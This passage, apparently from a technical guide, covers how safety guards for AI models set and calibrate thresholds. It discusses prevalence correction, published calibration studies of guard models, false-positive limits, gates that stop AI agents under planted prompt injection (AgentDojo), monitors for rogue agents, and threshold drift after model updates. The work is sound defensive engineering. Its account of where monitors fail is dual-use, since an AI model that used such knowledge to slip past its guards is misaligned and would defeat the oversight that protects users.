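The ranking hasn't changed, so the teacher's request still scores higher than the disguised attack. Both probabilities can be right on average, because 9.1% is an average over all requests with a sum of 0.57. If the weights put requests in the wrong order, only better weights or better detectors can fix that.

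Calibration needs far less data than refitting because it estimates one slope instead of a coefficient for every detector. The rule of ten therefore requires only 10 attacks, however many detectors the guard has. Ten would be too few in practice, because the intercept depends on the overall share of attacks, and estimating that share to within a fifth takes about 96 labelled attacks.

If the fitted slope is negative, higher sums go with lower risk, and the team should fix the weights before calibrating.

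Calibration may not hold for new attacks even when the ranking does. *RouteScan* applies Platt scaling to its regression's output, using validation data from the attacks it was trained on. In its hardest test on an unfamiliar type of jailbreak, the AUROC was still 0.954, but accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was only 84.7%.

### Correcting for prevalence

Teams often train on equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, which makes the predicted probabilities much too high for live traffic. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a change in how common each class is changes what a predicted probability means, and that corrections exist. For logistic regression, the correction is a change to the intercept:

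new intercept = old intercept + ln(live prevalence / (1 − live prevalence)) − ln(training prevalence / (1 − training prevalence))

If half the training examples are attacks, the log-odds of an attack in the training data are zero. If 0.1% of live requests are attacks, the intercept therefore shifts by ln(0.001/0.999), or −6.9. A prediction of 90% has log-odds of 2.2. The shift lowers them to −4.7, which gives a corrected probability of 0.9%.

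| Prediction after training on equal classes | 10% of traffic is harmful | 1% is harmful | 0.1% is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

The correction assumes that attacks have the same distribution of scores in live traffic as in the training data, and that harmless requests do too. This assumption fails if the harmless training examples are mostly difficult cases, such as innocent questions that mention weapons. Ordinary harmless traffic would then score lower than those examples, so a high score would be stronger evidence of an attack in live traffic than in the training data. The corrected probabilities for high-scoring requests would therefore be too low.

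The team also needs an estimate of the live prevalence, which it can get from a random audit. When attacks are rare, an estimate twice the true value roughly doubles the corrected probabilities. The same correction applies to a hand-set sum if its slope and intercept came from data with a higher share of attacks than live traffic.

### Good ranking with poor calibration

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, studied models that return a score for a decision instead of writing text. One of these is Jev, a general model whose developer claims its probabilities are well calibrated. For comparison, they built PCA-Ridge, a regularised logistic regression that takes 100 numbers summarising a text, and fitted it separately to each dataset.

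| Dataset | AUROC, PCA-Ridge | AUROC, Jev | ECE, PCA-Ridge | ECE, Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (records of AI agents' actions) | 0.882 | 0.768 | 0.151 | 0.076 |
| S-Labs (prompt injection) | 0.996 | 0.947 | 0.087 | 0.185 |
| WildGuardMix (harmful prompts) | 0.946 | 0.963 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| Aegis (harmful prompts) | 0.934 | 0.936 | 0.037 | 0.183 |
| SciDocs (relevance of documents) | 0.904 | 0.917 | 0.065 | 0.290 |
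| StackOverflow (relevance of documents) | 0.750 | 0.790 | 0.032 | 0.099 |

On ATBench, PCA-Ridge ranked the cases much better than Jev but had twice the calibration error. Overfitting is a likely reason for the higher error, because ATBench had only 500 training examples, while the other datasets had 2,000 each. PCA-Ridge still had the better Brier score on ATBench (0.165 against 0.200), because its better ranking outweighed its worse calibration. On the last three datasets, Jev ranked the cases slightly better, but its calibration error was three to five times that of PCA-Ridge.

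A team that trusts an uncalibrated score can let through far more attacks than it intends. On the prompt injection data, Qwen3Guard, a small guard model, ranked requests well, with an AUROC of 0.968, but its scores were far too low, and its ECE was 0.474. With calibrated scores, allowing every request below 0.15 would keep the share of attacks among allowed requests at or below 15%. With Qwen3Guard's scores, 47.8% of the allowed requests were attacks. When Messoudi and Mansar chose the threshold from labelled data instead, that share fell to 14.7%, and the guard still allowed 94.1% of harmless requests.

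### How well guard models are calibrated

Qwen3Guard is an extreme case, but other guard models also give unreliable probabilities. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for classifying prompts and 11.4% for responses. Several models gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, whether or not they were right. WildGuard's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 92.8% on a set of jailbreak prompts, but its ECE was 34.9%.

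Some of these averages are hard to interpret because two of the prompt benchmarks contain only harmful prompts. No guard can be calibrated for both those benchmarks and ordinary traffic without a prevalence correction.

Liu and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, a form of Platt scaling with no intercept that divides the log-odds by a single number, the temperature. They fitted each model's temperature on XSTest and applied it to the other benchmarks, with small and uneven effects. Average ECE fell from 14.4% to 14.0% for WildGuard on prompts, but rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for the best response classifier. A temperature fitted to 100 examples from the same source as the test data worked better.

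*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports much larger gains from fitting and testing on data from the same sources. The study covers six general-purpose language models and four dedicated guards on seven benchmarks, with about 200 examples from each. Temperature scaling cut the general models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so all six models were overconfident. A temperature of 9 reduces a confidence of 99.99% to about 73%.

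Temperature scaling moves every probability towards 0.5 but never past it, so no verdict changes at a threshold of 0.5. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless content, and it would flag the same content after scaling. Platt scaling can correct a bias like this because its intercept shifts all the scores up or down.

The dedicated guards had an average ECE of 0.13 on benchmarks that didn't overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for the general models. But all of Hu's benchmarks have roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, so even the scaled probabilities would be too high for ordinary traffic.

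Newer guard models can be better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.0875 for its own model, LLaDA-Guard, the lowest of the guards it compared. The paper also counts overconfident errors, which are wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence. This count is useful because a guard that sends reviewers only uncertain cases will never catch these errors.

When a guard combines several detectors, the calibration of the final score matters more than the calibration of each detector. A regression can give a smaller coefficient to an overconfident detector's log-odds, and Platt scaling can correct the combined score.

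### When probabilities matter

Probabilities are most useful when a guard has more than two actions. Suppose letting a harmful request through costs 100, wrongly stopping a harmless one costs 1, and sending any request to a reviewer costs 0.5. For a request with probability p of being harmful, the expected costs are:

- Allow: 100p
- Review: 0.5
- Stop: 1 − p

Allowing the request has the lowest expected loss when p is below 0.5%, stopping it does when p is above 50%, and review does in between. The guard would stop the request at the earlier prediction of 0.90, which came from training on equal classes, but would send it to a reviewer at the corrected probability of 0.9%. If the loss from missing a request for weapons instructions is 1,000 instead, the guard should allow such requests only when p is below 0.05%. The team can change this threshold without fitting a new model, provided the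 probabilities are accurate at such low values.

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an AI agent's planned tool calls before they run. The system uses a calibrated regression to choose whether to allow the plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it or send it back for revision. Fixed rules look for violations such as missing permissions or access to sensitive data. The regression uses nine features of the plan, including the number of steps, the total cost and whether any step deletes data. The researchers fitted it to 240 synthetic examples and calibrated it on another 60.

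| | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Before calibration | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Platt scaling | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.012 | 0.038 |

The researchers chose Platt scaling because isotonic regression could overfit 60 examples. They also say that Platt scaling had the lowest ECE, but in their own figures it was 0.001 above the lowest, a difference too small to be meaningful on 128 test plans.

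The calibrated score matters mainly when a plan has exactly one critical violation. The system then blocks the plan if the score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user to confirm it. On the synthetic test, adding the score to the rules left F1 for separating safe plans from unsafe ones at 0.949 but raised accuracy in choosing among the four actions from 0.367 to 0.641. Accuracy rose because the score changed 35 plans from "confirm" to "block", all correctly. But a rule that blocks every plan with a critical violation would have corrected the same 35, so the test should have included that rule as a comparison.

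This gain didn't require calibration. Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so some threshold on the uncalibrated score would have produced the same decisions.

The stated training, validation and test sets have 300, 63 and 128 cases, or 491 in total, but the dataset has only 428. The difference of 63 is the size of the validation set, so the test set may include the validation cases. The calibration results also conflict with another test, in which the calibrated score alone missed 64 of 103 unsafe plans at a threshold of 0.70. Each miss adds at least 0.09 to the total squared error, so the Brier score over the 128 test cases should be at least 0.045, not the reported 0.041.

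Even if the ECE is right, it applies only to data like the test set, where about 80% of the plans are unsafe. If the calibration data had the same mix and 1% of an agent's real plans were unsafe, a plan with a score of 0.75 would have about a 0.7% probability of being unsafe.

Probabilities also help a team plan its review queue. If 200 queued requests have an average probability of 30%, reviewers can expect to find about 60 harmful ones. Probabilities also let the team merge queues from several guards whose raw scores have different scales.

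Sorting a single queue requires only a good ranking. In Hu's test, sending the least confident half of the cases to reviewers cut the error rate on the rest from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B. For OLMo-2-7B, whose confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes, the error rate on the rest was still 24.7%. Temperature scaling would not change either result. *CorrectGuard* (2026) uses separate models to estimate whether a guard's verdict is right. On unfamiliar datasets, these models ranked verdicts well, but the best ECE was 0.206, so their estimates could help decide which verdicts to review first but not predict how many mistakes would remain.

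### When a threshold is enough

If a guard can only allow or stop a request, it doesn't need probabilities. The team can measure the detection and false-positive rates at several thresholds and calculate the cost of each:

cost per request = (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate + prevalence × cost of a miss × (1 − detection rate)

This formula sets the loss from a false positive to 1. Hu uses it to compare models, which doesn't require calibrated scores. OLMo-2-7B misses 54% of harmful content and wrongly flags 10% of harmless content, while Qwen2.5-32B misses 9% and wrongly flags 19%. If 5% of content is harmful and both mistakes are equally bad, OLMo-2-7B has the lower expected loss, at 0.12 against 0.18. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive, Qwen2.5-32B has the lower expected loss, at 0.22 against 0.36.

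A team with a fixed limit on false positives doesn't need probabilities either, because it can set the threshold from the scores of harmless requests, as the next section explains. If it later calibrates the score, it must also convert the threshold. In the invented guard, a threshold of 0.50 on the hand-set sum becomes a probability of 4.7%. If the team left the threshold at 0.50 after calibration, the guard would stop only requests with a sum of at least 0.80.

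## Keeping false positives within a limit

Even a small false-positive rate can affect many people. Suppose a guard screens a million requests a day and 0.1% of them are attacks. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 900 attacks and 9,990 harmless requests, so only 8.3% of the requests it flags are attacks. The table shows what would happen if the team could lower the false-positive rate without losing any detections.

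| False-positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Better detection would help much less. Catching all 1,000 attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% would raise the share only to 9.1%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson described this problem for software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. In the paper's example, a small network has 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even if the software catches both, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 gives about 100 false alarms, so only 2% of alarms are real. For two-thirds of them to be real, the rate has to be about one in 100,000. Axelsson expected operators to stop trusting the software if half its alarms were false, based on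 evidence from industrial settings such as power stations, because nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection.

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. *StepShield* (2026) tests monitors on records of agents, 8.1% of which had gone rogue. A language model judge caught 95.4% of the rogue agents with a false-positive rate of 5.6%, so about 60% of its alerts were right. A pattern-based monitor caught 86% but had a false-positive rate of 78%. Only 8.9% of its alerts were right, barely more than the 8.1% expected from picking records at random.

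A team can base its limit on how many flags its reviewers can handle. If they can check 2,000 requests a day and 900 of those will be attacks, they can handle 1,100 false positives, which is a rate of 0.11% if there are a million harmless requests a day. If the guard stops requests without review, the limit should depend on what users will tolerate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, someone who sends 50 harmless requests a day has a 39% chance of being stopped at least once that day, assuming the errors are independent. At 0.1%, the chance is 5%.

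### Choosing the threshold

To set the threshold, the team scores a sample of harmless requests that nobody used to choose or fit the weights, then sorts the scores. If the limit is 1% and the sample has 1,000 requests, a threshold that flags exactly ten of them has a false-positive rate of 1% on that sample. Its true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.55% to 1.8%, and another sample would have given a different threshold.

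In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets and made the obvious choice of threshold for each, the lowest one that kept the observed false-positive rate at or below 5%. The true rate was above 5% in about half of the datasets. Cross-validation, which averages the observed rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

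Their alternative belongs to Neyman-Pearson classification, which catches as many positive cases as possible while keeping one type of error below a limit. The team chooses a limit α and an acceptable chance δ of exceeding it. It sorts the n harmless scores from lowest to highest and uses the k-th score as a cut-off, flagging only requests that score above it. The chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds α is then at most:

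sum over j from k to n of C(n, j) × (1 − α)ʲ × αⁿ⁻ʲ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. The formula works because the cut-off is too low only if at least k of the n scores fall below the ideal cut-off, which exactly a fraction α of all harmless requests exceed. Each score falls below the ideal cut-off with probability 1 − α, so the sum is a binomial probability. The team uses the smallest k that makes the sum δ or less.

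The strictest cut-off is the highest harmless score in the sample, where k = n and the sum is (1 − α)ⁿ. If even that is above δ, the sample is too small, so the minimum size is:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Showing with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is within the limit requires at least 299 harmless cases for a limit of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. A team should collect more than the minimum, because a small sample forces the cut-off higher than necessary. The table shows how many harmless cases in the sample can score above the cut-off at 95% confidence.

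| Harmless cases in the sample | Limit of 1% | Limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 (0.4%) | sample too small |
| 10,000 | 83 (0.83%) | 4 (0.04%) |
| 100,000 | 948 (0.95%) | 83 (0.083%) |

### Why the method works for any score

The method uses only the order of the scores, which Platt scaling doesn't change, so it works equally well for a hand-set sum and a fitted regression without calibrating either. The guarantee holds even for a useless score, although the guard would then catch few attacks.

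Setting a threshold to limit false positives doesn't require labelled attacks. According to *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018), the minimum sample size applies only to the harmless cases held out to set the threshold, not to the training data. Developers can therefore limit the false positives of a new guard with hand-set weights before anyone has attacked it.

The guarantee assumes that the harmless cases are independent of each other and come from the same population as live traffic. Ten thousand requests from 50 heavy users are not independent, so it is safer to take one request per user.

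Unlabelled attacks in the sample can also push the cut-off too high. Suppose a team samples 10,000 requests without labelling them. Ten are attacks, and nine of these have the highest scores in the sample. With a limit of 1%, the nine attacks are among the 83 requests allowed above the cut-off, which makes the guard slightly too lenient. With a limit of 0.1%, only four requests can score above the cut-off, so the cut-off would be an attack's score and the guard would miss most attacks. Reviewers can prevent this by checking requests from the highest score down until they reach the fifth harmless one, which takes 14 checks here.

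### A risk budget with fixed weights

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed weights with a different kind of guarantee. Its gate checks each action an AI agent proposes and stops the agent if the action's score is above a threshold. The score is a weighted sum of yes-or-no features, limited to between 0 and 1. The researchers fixed the weights before choosing the threshold.

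Every action starts with 0.05 points. An action that sends data out of the system gets another 0.25, plus 0.07 for being risky, for a total of 0.37. If the agent read private data earlier but nothing links that data to this action, the total rises to 0.63. If the private data reaches the action, the total is 0.99.

The researchers choose the threshold by conformal risk control, a method for keeping an average loss within a budget. They replay n recorded episodes at each possible threshold and count those in which harm occurs before the gate stops the agent. They then use the highest threshold that satisfies:

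(1 + harmful episodes) / (n + 1) ≤ budget

With 492 calibration episodes and a budget of 5%, at most 23 can be harmful. This limit guarantees that the expected share of harmful new episodes, averaged over possible calibration samples, stays within the budget, though a particular batch can still exceed it. The guarantee assumes that old and new episodes are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, and that nobody changes the scorer or the definition of harm after calibration.

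This limits the harm that gets through, not the false-positive rate, and a gate that stopped every episode would satisfy it. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tools, one of the gates came close to doing that:

| Agent's model | Harmful episodes, no gate | Harmful episodes, 5% budget | Episodes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 3.5% | about 52% |
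| Qwen3-14B | 22.5% | 4.1% | about 99% |

The gate gives the scorer only the earlier records that are linked to the proposed action. For Qwen2.5, this lowered the share of episodes stopped by 16 percentage points compared with giving it the whole history, but the same number of randomly chosen records lowered it about as much. Several weights add points for any private or suspicious record the scorer is given, so giving it fewer records lowers its scores whichever records they are. Yu and colleagues also haven't had anyone independently check the rules for counting an episode as harmful.

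The same formula can limit false positives if the team counts flagged harmless requests instead of harmful episodes and uses the lowest threshold that satisfies the formula. A 1% limit then needs only 99 harmless cases instead of 299, because the limit holds on average over possible samples, not with 95% confidence for the team's own sample.

Keeping false positives within a limit therefore doesn't require learned weights, but better weights can catch more attacks within the same limit, as the web firewall tests showed at a false-positive rate of 1%. In *AID*, Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence from detectors of toxic and hateful text. They trained a model to choose different detector weights for each input. This raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.21 over the best single detector and beat methods that needed no labels for the task, including equal weights and taking the maximum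 score. Because they measured AUROC, it's unclear how much detection would improve at a fixed false-positive rate.

### Rates reported for deployed guards

The first version of Anthropic's guard had separate classifiers for prompts and answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried combinations of the two thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within three limits. One limit allowed at most 0.5% more refusals than an unguarded system on multi-turn WildChat conversations. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the guard increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Given the sample size, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.23 to 0.59 points.

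Cunningham and colleagues compare that 0.38% with the 0.05% flagged by the newer version, which uses fixed weights. But their own implementation of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so the improvement may be much smaller than it looks. Two intermediate designs refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed about 40 and 8 times as much compute as the newer version.

These figures include all refusals, even those of real attacks, so 0.05% is close to an upper limit on the false-positive rate. At a million queries a day, that would mean at most about 500 wrongly refused queries.

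*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that Uber uses for its customer-facing agents. The guard compares each request and answer with descriptions of what the agent should and shouldn't handle, instead of adding up detector scores. On the researchers' own benchmark, it approved 4.7% of the cases it should have blocked, compared with 25.0% for a general language-model guard. The researchers call the rate of wrongly blocked requests in production "very low".

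### Comparing two methods on live traffic

The fairest way to compare a hand-set sum with a regression is to run both on the same live traffic. The current method makes the decisions while the new one runs in shadow mode, where the team records its verdicts without acting on them. Uber's guard started in shadow mode, and its team used the traffic to find legitimate requests missing from the allowlist.

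Shadow mode can catch mistakes before they affect anyone. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for fabricated text in an AI agent's output. On its first production run, a rule against repeated text fired on star ratings that about ten sources legitimately repeated. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without firing. If it ran once a day, this shows only, with 95% confidence, that it would fire on fewer than about 11% of days.

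Both methods need thresholds that give the same false-positive rate, and the team can set these from one sample of harmless requests. Reviewers then label the live requests that only one method flagged, without knowing which method it was. Suppose they get these results for attacks:

| | New method flags | New method misses |
|---|---|---|
| Current method flags | 400 | 12 |
| Current method misses | 30 | unknown |

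McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 42 attacks on which the methods disagree. If the methods were equally good, we would expect each to be right on about half of them. The test statistic is (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12), or 7.7, which gives a p-value of 0.0055. The exact binomial version gives 0.008. A difference this large would be unlikely if the methods were equally good.

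The new method caught 430 attacks and the current one caught 412, so the new method's detection rate is 4.4% higher in relative terms, no matter how many attacks both missed. If the new method truly catches 70% of the attacks that only one method catches, the team needs about 47 such attacks for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05.

McNemar's test assumes that the attacks are independent. If one person sent 25 of the 30 attacks that only the new method caught, those 25 are closer to one piece of evidence than to 25. Counting each attacker or campaign once is safer, even though it leaves fewer disagreements to compare.

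The comparison may also favour the new method. Attackers can see what the current guard blocks and adjust to it, but they get no feedback from a method in shadow mode. Some of the new method's advantage could disappear once it starts making the decisions.

With AI agents, the current guard's decisions also affect what happens next. If it stops an agent at the third action, the recording has no fourth action for the new method to score. Yu and colleagues show that replaying recorded episodes gives the same result as running a gate live only if the gate doesn't affect the agent before its first stop. A guard that sends warnings or prompts the agent to try again doesn't meet this condition.

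### Rates by language and user group

An overall false-positive rate within the limit can hide much higher rates in small groups. If 95% of harmless requests are in English and 0.8% of those are flagged, 4.8% of harmless requests in other languages can be flagged while the overall rate is still 1%. Similarly, some SpamAssassin rules fired on legitimate Japanese mail.

The subject of a request can affect the false positive rate as much as its language does. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. A chemistry teacher could therefore get refusals far more often than the guard's 0.05% average.

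To check each group with the order-statistic method at a 1% limit and 95% confidence, the team needs at least 299 harmless cases per group. With 20 languages, the team can expect about one to exceed the limit. To be 95% confident that none does, it can divide δ by 20, which raises the minimum to 597 cases per language.

If one group's false positive rate is too high, raising the threshold for that group would reduce it. But the guard would also catch fewer attacks from that group, and attackers could switch to whichever language has the highest threshold. Improving the detector that causes the mistakes avoids both problems, and subtracting each detector's contribution in turn, as described earlier, can help identify that detector.

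### Ties in point scores

When scores are whole points, often no threshold gives a false positive rate exactly at the limit. Suppose that in a sample of 10,000 harmless requests, 120 score 5 or more and 40 score 6 or more. A threshold of 5 flags 1.2% of them and a threshold of 6 flags 0.4%, so a limit of 1% requires a threshold of 6. Comparing this point score with a regression that flags a full 1% would be unfair to the point score, so the team should set the regression to flag 0.4% too.

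Ties also matter for the guarantee, which covers only requests that score above the cut-off. The order-statistic method gives a cut-off of 5 in this sample, so a guard that stops requests at or above its threshold needs a threshold of 6. The guarantee still holds with ties, but Tong and colleagues note that their formula gives the exact chance of exceeding the limit only when scores are continuous.

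A more detailed score, such as the classifier's unrounded output, is a better way to break ties at 5 than random selection. Stopping a random 75% of the requests that score exactly 5 would bring the false positive rate to 1%, but the guard would then treat identical requests differently, and an attacker could try again.

### Monitoring after release

Once the guard is running, reviewers can estimate its false-positive rate from a random sample of its flags. When attacks are rare:

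false-positive rate ≈ share of all requests flagged × share of reviewed flags that were mistakes

In the opening example, the guard flags 1.09% of requests and 91.7% of those flags are mistakes, so it wrongly flags 1.0% of all requests. The share of requests flagged isn't enough by itself to track false positives, because it also rises when attacks increase.

A guard's false-positive rate can change sharply when the model it protects is updated, even if the guard stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied linear probes like the one in Anthropic's guard. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the protected model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold. They ran 18 tests in two phases, covering 16 public model updates. The false-positive rate at least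 doubled in eight of the nine first-phase tests and two of the nine second-phase tests. In one second-phase test it fell by at least half, so the probe had become too lenient.

In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the opening example, that would mean flagging about 151,000 harmless requests per day instead of about 10,000. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in the tests where the rate moved this much, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. The update shifted the scores of harmless and harmful prompts without changing their order much.

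Shire and Kim compared ways to detect such changes across many layers of the models. Rules based on AUROC detected only 1.9% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. A check that estimated the new rate from the mean and standard deviation of scores on stored harmless prompts detected 91.8% of these cases and correctly cleared 89.8% of the others. A general test for any change in the score distribution detected more of these cases but cleared only 54.3% of the others, so it would raise many needless alarms.

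Recomputing the threshold from stored harmless prompts fixed the problem without new labels. In the first phase, it brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. The researchers used a plain quantile, which doesn't allow for sampling error. They note that Tong and colleagues' guarantee could apply to the reset threshold if the prompts come from the guard's own traffic and the team scores them after the update.

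Stored prompts don't reflect changes in what users ask for, so the team also needs a new sample of harmless traffic from time to time. Resetting the threshold automatically from unlabelled traffic is risky because, if attacks rise to 2% of requests during a large campaign, a threshold that always flags the top-scoring 1% of requests would miss at least half of them.

The team should reset the threshold after changing the weights, scaling constants or detectors, and after adding a detector, which can raise the false-positive rate. If the guard uses a probe, the team should also reset the threshold whenever the protected model changes. This applies even when a change lowers every score, because the old threshold would then flag fewer harmless requests than the limit allows and miss attacks that a lower threshold could catch.
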